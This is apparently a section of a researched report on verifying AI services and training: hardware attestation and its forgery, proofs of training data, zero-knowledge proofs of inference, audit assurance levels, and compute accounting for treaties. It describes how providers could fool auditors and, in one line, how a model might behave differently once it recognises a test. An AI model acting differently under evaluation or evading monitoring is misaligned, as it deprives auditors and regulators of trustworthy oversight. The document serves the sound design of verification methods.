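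Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that the machine belongs to Azure. The chip measures a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system, and that layer produces the evidence about the rest. Microsoft has released the layer's source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the build, so they can't check whether a report corresponds to that code.

Amazon's Nitro has the simplest arrangement. Amazon signs one document that covers both the software and the platform, and the customer trusts Amazon. Unlike Intel's and AMD's TEEs, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so the engineer doesn't count it as a TEE and thinks it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

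According to the Ritual engineer, customers of all three clouds end up trusting the operator. That seems a fair summary, but it is less damaging than it sounds. A hospital that runs M itself on machines rented from Google has already decided that Google is unlikely to attack it. Attestation then protects the hospital against narrower threats, such as a careless administrator or an intruder in the cloud's management software.

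### The chip maker, the supply chain and the building

Every attestation depends on the chip maker to certify only the keys of genuine chips, keep its own signing key safe, and design hardware without serious flaws. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, and points out that a government could then order them to hand over the keys in secret. The engineer calls this speculative. The risk would matter most when one state checks another, because the verifier may have to trust a company that answers to the other side's government.

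Someone could also tamper with a server between the factory and the data centre. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before it seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams inspect the server again when it arrives, before it can receive a certificate.

After delivery, the remaining question is who can open the machine. Intel (2026) describes which threats its memory protection covers. The basic mode uses access controls and encryption, and the stronger mode adds a cryptographic check that detects some changes to the data.

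| Protection of memory | Against software | Against physical attack, basic mode | Against physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Preventing changes to data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Preventing the return of old data | Yes | No | No |

Intel's hardware is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the machine's other software, but it offers much less protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

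### The forged reports of October 2025

In October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations for current Intel systems, used Intel's keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation, and extracted protected secrets from AMD systems. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The Ritual engineer reports that a forged Intel report passed at Intel's highest trust level, and that no firmware update can fix chips already in use.

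The makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel (2025) had just responded to similar research on older chips by saying that its memory encryption doesn't protect against such attacks, as it had explained in 2021. It didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. A day later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on newer chips, including the Xeon 6 line. AMD (2025) said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were outside its product's scope too.

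Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to protect against. He and Intel disagree partly about what customers were led to expect. His objection is strong where companies say a TEE removes the need to trust the machine's owner. But Intel is right that it promised less in its own documents, and a verifier should rely on those.

Some people who work on these systems already had modest expectations of them. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, said it was a bad idea to design for removing the host from the circle of trust. In remarks that the Ritual engineer quotes, Glaze argues that confidential computing is useful because it makes forcing a cloud company to reveal its customers' data too expensive.

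The hardware has changed little since then. Intel recommends its stronger memory mode, which some of its recent processors already had, as additional protection against one kind of physical attack. In its April 2026 paper, Intel still rates that mode's physical protection as partial at best. AMD's next server processors, due to start shipping in the last quarter of 2026, add unspecified mitigations against physical attacks, according to the hardware site WhatPSU in *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture*. A line in a product description is not evidence that forgery has become infeasible.

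Attackers don't always need physical access either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 study in which researchers forged AMD's attestation reports without it.

Intel engineers are also working on a way to identify a machine's owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, acknowledge that a report from an Intel TEE doesn't identify who operates the machine. They propose a separate signed statement linking a chip's identity number to a named owner for a limited period. A hospital that trusts Google's guards could then confirm that its notes were going to one of Google's machines. The proposal is a July 2026 draft, and it relies on the signer being honest.

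### When the prover owns the machine

Physical attacks matter much less to a customer who fears a third party. Suppose the hospital runs M itself on machines rented from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or other customers. A physical attacker would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, attach equipment to the right server, and leave unnoticed. The cloud company wants to prevent this as much as the hospital does, because one exposed theft could cost it far more than the data are worth.

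The situation is different when the hospital buys access to M from a provider that owns its servers, and wants to know whether the provider is cheating. The provider controls access to the building and employs the guards, so the party being checked controls the physical protection that Intel advises customers to examine. It can take a machine out of service for as long as it likes, and the equipment costs very little compared with a single AI server.

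Checking more often doesn't help against a provider that can forge valid reports. Every false report passes, so 300 checks are no more likely to expose the provider than one. A single stolen key can sign any number of reports, so the provider can deceive more customers without stealing another key.

A commercial provider may still decide not to forge reports. Forgery is deliberate fraud that employees would know about and could reveal. For a company that only wants to save money by quantizing its model, the legal risk and loss of reputation probably outweigh the savings. Attestation can therefore deter a covert adversary even though the hardware can't prevent forgery.

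That reasoning is weak for a state that needs to hide a forbidden AI system. The state can assign the work to a few people with security clearances, and its engineers may be far more capable than a university team. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but Ansari found that they were ready only if the deployer, the party that runs the model, cooperated. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state acting as the deployer.

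The verifier can regain some protection by sharing custody of the machine. The servers could be kept in a building that neither side controls alone, or behind seals and cameras that both sides inspect. Some proposals for international agreements avoid relying on the prover's chips at all. Requiring reports from two independent makers' chips, as Apple does, would also make forgery harder, although a single owner would still have physical access to both chips.

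Other evidence can limit the damage from a forged report. If the hospital has M's weights, it can still rerun a random sample of its own requests. Comparing outputs from several independent operators can also expose false ones, but the Ritual engineer points out that each additional operator that receives the patients' notes is another that could leak them.

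## Can anyone check how a model was trained?

A rerun, a proof or an attestation can show that a summary came from M's weights, but not how the provider produced those weights. Suppose the hospital pays the provider to train M further on notes from patients who consented. The provider can then claim that it ran the agreed training steps, that those steps used the approved notes, and that no other data went into the model.

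Each claim about how a model was trained needs its own evidence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes a developer that trains a model first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data. A truthful record of the later training would support the claims about the training steps and the use of the trust's data, but the scraped data would still have shaped the model.

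### Why training is harder to check than a reply

Training repeats one calculation many times. Each step takes a batch of examples, measures the model's loss on them (how badly it predicts them), and changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Checking a large training run by repeating it takes as much computing power as the original run, whereas a single reply can be repeated in seconds. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. It would also need their training data, which many developers keep secret.

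Rounding errors cause more trouble when someone checks a training run than when they check a reply. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small rounding differences between two kinds of GPU grow until the runs end with different models.

You also can't tell from the finished weights which data produced them. A model with a single weight that starts at 5 would end at 4.4 after training on two examples that lower the weight by 0.2 and 0.4, or on two others that lower it by 0.3 each. A real model has billions of weights, so an accidental match is very unlikely, but a dishonest trainer can look for a false training history that leads to the same weights.

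### Proof-of-learning

The early proposals relied on records that the trainer keeps during training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a signed tree of hashes covering the data and settings, and assumes that training repeats exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, dropped that assumption. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of hired computers. Their method works like this:

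1. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every k steps. It also records the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch.
2. The verifier checks the starting weights, which must either look random or come from a model with its own proof.
3. The verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most and repeats their k steps.
4. The trainer passes if each result lies within a distance δ of the saved checkpoint.

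The tolerance δ allows for numerical noise. Jia and colleagues wanted faking a record to take at least as much work as training the model, and argued that their method achieved this.

Later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found that proof-of-learning does not reliably verify how a model was trained. According to Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, methods that compare weights within a tolerance are not robust and can accept false records.

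Even if the cost guarantee had held, it would have been too weak for a claim about data. A company that trained on stolen medical records might gladly pay for a second training run to hide the fact. Choi and colleagues therefore require protection against any trainer with a feasible amount of computing power. In their terms, a sound method needs two properties:

- **Faithfulness:** if training on the declared data could not have produced the declared checkpoints, the verifier detects it.
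- **Uniqueness:** the trainer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights through a valid record.

### Looking for traces of the declared data

Choi and colleagues call a method that meets this standard a "Proof-of-Training-Data". They offer tests that make lying harder, but don't claim to have such a method.

To support uniqueness, they don't let the trainer choose the starting weights or data order. A hash of the whole dataset, combined with a short random number, determines both. Changing one bit of one example changes the hash, and therefore the starting weights and data order, which makes it very hard to design a false dataset to fit a particular run.

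For faithfulness, they use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. They measure this for an example d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2. If the loss on d falls from 3.2 to 3.0 during the interval in which the trainer says it used d, then M rises from 0 to 0.2. A similar rise across many examples is evidence that the trainer used them. In experiments with GPT-2, this test detected when a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of an interval's data. Testing 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any intervals that the verifier repeats.

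The memory test can't find undeclared data because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try, but repeating an interval can reveal it. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of an interval's data, the repeated interval ended with noticeably different weights. A verifier has the resources to repeat only a few intervals, though, so small additions may go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't yet detect copyright violations or data that plant a backdoor.

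The tests also don't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. The verifier needs access to the weights and training data, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

### Repeating the training exactly

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which erases most differences between GPUs. Differences can remain when a number is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the method rounded to whole numbers, one GPU might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while another computed 2.5001 and rounded to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

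With these logs, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two can compare hashes to find the first disputed step, much as Verde does.

The main limitation is the size of the logs. For GPT-2, they took about 20 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. Choi and colleagues trained a similar model on 8.8 billion tokens, which would require about 340 terabytes of logs if the logs grow in proportion to the text. The auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step, so almost all of the logged data is wasted.

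An auditor who repeats the whole run gets strong evidence for all three claims. If the hospital fixed the starting weights, notes and settings beforehand, and the auditor ends up with exactly the provider's weights, then other data had almost no way to influence the model. The trainer still has a little freedom in the rounding choices, but Srivastava and colleagues consider this freedom too small for planting a chosen backdoor. However, the hospital has to pay for the training twice and find an auditor to whom the provider will show M.

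Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a way to check training without a second full run. Their software fingerprints the weights and data at every step, signs the fingerprints into a chain, and replays randomly chosen steps during training. On a model with 2 billion weights, this took at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of ordinary training. A verifier with access to the data can check whether a particular example was in the training set. The chain can also expose undeclared training, because it has to run unbroken from known starting weights to the final ones.

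The weak point is the program that signs the chain, because it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't forge or alter its behaviour. That may be enough for their main purpose, a public leaderboard for machine-learning research, but it is a strong assumption when the trainer is a state. Their formal version replaces this assumption with cryptographic proofs, which would be much slower.

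### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training could convince the hospital without an auditor who sees everything. For every training step, the proof has to cover the forward pass, as a proof of inference does, plus the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and the change to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 10 million weights.

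ZkAudit, another 2024 system, is more directly useful for questions about data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. Auditors can then ask about the data or the model, and the developer answers with further proofs. Proving took 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million weights.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove when most of the weights stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. *VeriLoRA*, presented by Liao, Wang and colleagues in February 2026, proves every part of a LoRA training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. The paper describes proving as about a thousand times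 slower than running the step alone, but its timings for the smallest model, 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 with one, give a factor of about 140.

If the hospital had 10,000 notes and each took one such step, that model would take two and a half hours to train and the proofs would take two weeks. This might be acceptable for a model the hospital expects to use for years. Xia and colleagues list another LoRA system, VFT, at 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. VFT can also combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate.

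Liang and colleagues' method checks the finished model instead of the training steps. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some texts, and then proves what loss the model has on them. The amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate timings for the model's main operations, run on made-up numbers, and nobody has timed a complete proof.

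Although its name is short for "proof of training", such a proof tests the finished model, which makes it useful for checking results. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which further training on biomedical papers cut a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, and the hospital could ask for proof of a similar improvement. But a model that reached the same loss by training on stolen notes would also pass.

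### A proposal for the largest training runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that proofs could cover even the most expensive training runs while adding only 2 to 10% to the cost. They report that Baker and colleagues had estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times.

Most of the saving comes from proving only small samples. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the model. During training, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, while a device controlled by the auditor records traffic between the machines, which makes it harder to invent a run. The auditor later picks a step, the developer repeats it, and a proof covers a random sample of the numbers involved. If 1% of those numbers were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss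 the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, by the usual spot-check formula. A running total in the proofs could also show that the run stayed below a legal threshold for computing power, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations.

Most of this doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, and they base their estimate for a model with 405 billion weights largely on that result. They say the full design's performance targets are "not yet measured". One common way of splitting a model across GPUs still has no efficient repeatable version. They also write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, since Kaizen and VeriLoRA have done it in finite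 fields for larger models.

The word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast, though a detailed one. The paper estimates that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, and it lists 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which matter for today's leading models.

### Which methods support which claims

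| Method | The agreed steps ran | The declared data were used | No other data were used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Weak evidence, since false records can pass | Weak evidence | No |
| Memory tests with some retraining | For the repeated intervals | Good statistical evidence | Only if the additions are large |
| Full rerun with rounding logs | Yes, with an honest auditor | Yes | Yes, from the agreed starting weights |
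| Signed chain with random replays | Yes, if nobody can forge the chain | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Proof of every fine-tuning step | Yes | Yes, for the committed data | Only since the original model |
| Proof of the finished model's loss | No | No | No |
| Proposed proofs of frontier training | By design, for sampled steps | By design | By design, if the record is complete |

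A training record can show that no other data were used only from the point where the record begins. If the provider proves every step of the hospital's fine-tuning, the hospital knows that only approved notes were used in that stage, but M had already learned from whatever data its developer used earlier. To cover that earlier training, Jia and colleagues propose a chain of proofs going back to the random starting weights, but no developer of a leading model is known to have published one.

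Training also has to be recorded as it happens. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses training logs to show that "unlearning" an example, or removing its influence from a model, isn't always well defined. If training with a patient's record and training without it both produce the same weights, inspecting those weights can't establish whether the trainer used the record.

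As with reruns, a record of M's training can't reveal a second model that the provider trained off the record.

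## Can an auditor know that the tested model is the one in use?

Most evidence about how a model behaves comes from evaluations, which score its replies to test inputs. Suppose an auditor tests M on 500 randomly chosen requests of the kind the hospital sends, and M never reveals one patient's details to another. The auditor can then be 95% confident that M leaks on fewer than 0.6% of such requests. But the hospital can rely on that figure only if its summaries come from the model the auditor tested. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model that leaks 20% of the time, the service leaks on at least 2% of requests overall.

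### From the test to the service

Four steps connect the auditor's result to the hospital's summaries.

1. The provider commits to M by publishing a hash of its weights before the tests begin. Without a commitment, the auditor's report covers only a name, which the provider could later give to a different file.
2. The auditor runs the tests on the committed weights. An auditor who has only API access can't tell whether this happened, because the provider could answer the auditor from a more careful model.
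3. The provider puts the committed weights into service. Otherwise the result may be correct for a model that no customer uses.
4. Someone checks live outputs against the commitment, using reruns, proofs or attestations. Without these checks, the hospital has only the provider's word that it deployed M and hasn't replaced it since.

An honest company can also deploy a different model from the one the auditor tested. It might quantize M after the audit to save money, or train it further to fix a problem the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions at once, including previews for partners and models fine-tuned for particular customers. An accurate audit of the best-known version can still mislead a customer who receives another one.

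Even if all four steps hold, M may behave differently in service if it can recognise a test.

### What the weights leave out

A service's behaviour also depends on the system around the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to that system that make an audit out of date. The company might edit the system prompt, relax a filter, connect a new tool, or change the rules that route requests between models, perhaps only for some users or at certain times of day. These changes leave the weights, and therefore their hash, the same.

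A provider can commit to many of these parts too, by hashing the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules. Other parts, such as a search index or the service's memory of each user, can't stay fixed. If the service routes requests among three models, the auditor has to test all three. The auditor also has to test the assembled system, because parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software lets it make a long series of tool calls.

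How long a result stays valid depends partly on what the auditor tested. If M can't write a working cyberattack even with its filters removed, relaxing a filter later won't give it that ability, though further training or a new tool might. If the auditor found only that the filters stop M from producing an attack, the result depends on those filters staying the same.

Frequent updates make it impractical to repeat the whole audit after every change, for example when an audit takes three weeks and the system prompt changes every week. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new review. Automated monitoring would flag or downgrade a certificate when one of its conditions no longer held. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if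 it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. The AI industry hasn't agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

### Proving a test score without revealing the model

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed a way to tie a test score to a model whose weights stay private. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The method works like this:

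1. Software converts the model's computation into equations and creates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. The provider runs the model on the test inputs and proves that each output is correct. Every proof includes a hash of the weights.
3. The provider publishes either all the proofs or a single proof of the overall score.
4. Later, a customer can challenge the provider to prove that a particular live reply came from weights with the same hash.

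The provider can send a reply at once and prove it afterwards, and random challenges work as spot checks on the whole service.

Publishing all the proofs also reveals the model's outputs, which lets outsiders analyse the results in more detail. They might find, for example, that a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces than on others. But a competitor could use the same outputs to train a copy of the model, so some providers would rather prove only the overall score.

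South and colleagues measured what it took to prove one output from several small models:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (one part) | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

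The work needed to produce a proof depends on how many operations the model performs, which is partly why proofs for nanoGPT took longer than those for an image generator with four times as many weights. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token it generates. Proving nanoGPT's one-token answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take 16 days if the proofs ran one after another, though several machines could share the work.

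These figures are now out of date. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each in under an hour and a half, so computing time is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs of short evaluations.

A proof of a score doesn't show that the test was good. The provider runs the model, so it has to see the questions and could train the model on them beforehand. It could also run many tests and publish only the favourable results.

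### Running the test inside protected hardware

An auditor can keep the questions secret from the provider by running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed such a system in *Attestable Audits* for auditors and providers who don't trust each other with their files.

1. In an optional first step, the provider sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a quantized copy. The TEE signs a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's.
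2. For the audit, the provider sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. A public log stores the attestation.
3. In service, a TEE loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the log. Each customer receives a reply with an attestation covering the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

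If a summary revealed another patient's details, the hospital could use the attestation to show a regulator which audit the model had passed.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU:

| | 4-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
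|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the MMLU exam | 51.4% | 58.9% |

In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times is for a CPU without the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. They expect a version using protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Even that estimate may be too high, because Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller loss on an H100.

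The optional quantization step lets a provider have a smaller copy of the model audited and then deploy the original, on the grounds that the two are similar. In the prototype, the copy scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its lower precision and a difference in context size. In an audit for dangerous abilities, a weaker copy could pass where the deployed model would fail.

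The design also depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have forged attestations from current chips. An auditor can repeat the test on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result harder to produce. But each additional trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them would leak both.

Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such mutually protected evaluations by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used OpenMined software on protected H100 GPUs, but only with small systems that weren't in production.

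### What auditors obtain in practice

Few auditors have anything like this. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the access of the one before. These levels give a sense of how far current audits fall short.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with API access to several versions and some internal information | The auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
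| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with logits, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The company's internal test results are reproducible, and it followed its own release rules | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and records of computing use | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
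| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing, even if it has tried to evade it | New evasion techniques and compromised hardware supplies |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

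Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but auditors only confirm that the model they examined is the one in use from AAL-2 onward. So even the best audits at the time could leave the hospital's question unanswered. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be achievable by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets.

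Ansari's September 2026 ratings of 20 mechanisms also show what the vendors themselves offer. They draw on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as they stood in May 2026 and a briefer survey of Amazon's. Four of the mechanisms would help connect an evaluation to a live service:

| Mechanism | Estimated readiness | What the vendors offered |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of evaluation results | Now | Amazon, Google and OpenAI had evaluation tools, but none signed the results cryptographically |
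| Attestation that a reply came from a TEE | 2 to 3 years | Google and Amazon sold protected machines, but no vendor offered attested replies through its model API |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of replies | 5 to 10 years | None |
| A signed certificate for each reply | 5 to 10 years | None, though Anthropic and Google signed parts of a model's reasoning |

The signatures on a model's reasoning let its provider recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back, but they don't give the customer independent evidence of which model ran.

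These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one point on the other two. The forecast for zero-knowledge proofs already looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic released its FlashProve prototype two months later. Evaluation reporting is the only mechanism in the table that vendors already provide, and it still requires the reader to trust whoever wrote the report.

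### Government access before release

The US government may now examine a model before most people can use it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. Developers could provide this access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, so the public release might come much later. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

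Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. If developers need approval, they have a reason to submit a more cautious version than the one they plan to sell.

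The order doesn't require a developer to show that the model it releases is the one the government examined. The framework might, but outsiders can't check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House hadn't published the framework it finalised in August. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The administration then refused to produce key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the withheld records include a seven-page framework dated July 31.

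The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. These centres could improve the tests, but they would still need evidence that the developer later released the model they had tested.

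The same four steps that connect an audit to the hospital's service would provide that evidence here. The developer would commit to the weights and the surrounding system, and the government would test exactly those. If the developer later published the weights, anyone could compare their hash with the commitment. If the weights stayed private, outsiders would need proofs or attestations from the live service. None of the vendors in Ansari's survey offered either.

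A mismatch could arise without the developer deceiving the government. Testing a model early gives the developer time to fix any problems found, and any fix to the weights changes their hash. The government would then have to decide whether to test the new version before release. Even if the hashes matched, the public would know only that the government had examined the released model, not what it had found, because the tests are classified.

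## Can anyone show that nothing else was computed?

Suppose the hospital has good evidence that every summary came from M and that M passed its audit. The provider could still have copied the patients' notes to another rack and trained a second model on them. To rule that out, the hospital would need evidence that the provider's machines did the declared work and nothing else (the no-other-computation claim).

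A valid proof can show that a computation took place, but not whether a second one did, because the first would look the same either way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes the same asymmetry in what states can prove about their AI capabilities. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need to supply many kinds of evidence to show that it lacks one.

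A verifier can check that nothing else was computed only because computing power is finite. A site with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, undeclared work used at most 360,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as showing that there aren't enough chip-hours left for a violation. The verifier needs a complete list of machines and a good estimate of how long the declared work should have kept them busy. Memory and communications matter too, since undeclared work needs to store its data and send out its results.

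The unexplained remainder never reaches zero, so accounting can rule out only large jobs. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. That may be enough for a treaty on the most advanced models, but it doesn't help the hospital much. Fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 notes can take one GPU less than three hours, which is too little computation to detect by accounting in a large data centre. The hospital has to rely on its contract, the law and the provider's employees to guard against a job that small.

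### Confinement, timing and erasure

Computer scientists worked on parts of this problem long before modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on someone's confidential data without letting the program pass the data on. He wanted to confine any program, even a malicious one, so that it would be "unable to leak data". He accepted that some programs that normally work would fail under such restrictions.

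It is hard to show that nothing else was computed because information can escape in many ways. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, sorts these into three groups. Legitimate channels are the program's declared outputs, and storage channels include files and network connections. Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody designed for communication, such as the timing of an event or a machine's power use.

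Confinement limits what anyone could gain from an undeclared computation, though it doesn't show that none ran. A secretly trained model is of little use if neither the model nor anything it produces can leave the building.

In 2004 Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published a method for checking what a small device holds in its memory, called software-based attestation. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum of its memory in an order that depends on the challenge. A device with altered memory needs extra steps to produce the right answer, so it responds late. This method requires no secret key in the hardware, unlike the attestations that modern chips sign. But the verifier must know exactly how fast the device is and be sure that no other machine is helping it.

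In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed proofs of secure erasure. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, and the device must return a value that depends on all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite whatever it held before. If a device with 1,000 bits of memory kept 100 old bits, it would have room for only 900 of the new ones, and its chance of guessing the other 100 would be one in 2^100.

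### Four questions about a state's computing

For an international agreement on AI, Baker and colleagues' distinction between declared and undeclared computing leads to four questions:

1. Are the declared uses of computing accurate?
2. Do the declared models, data and code have the required properties?
3. Do the declared uses account for all the capacity of known sites?
4. Are there large sites that nobody has declared?

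Reruns, proofs and attestations can help establish that declarations are accurate, and evaluations can test for the required properties. Showing that nothing else was computed depends on accounting for known capacity and ruling out unknown sites. Undeclared work could use spare capacity, run as part of a declared job, send its results out inside ordinary outputs, or take place at an undeclared site.

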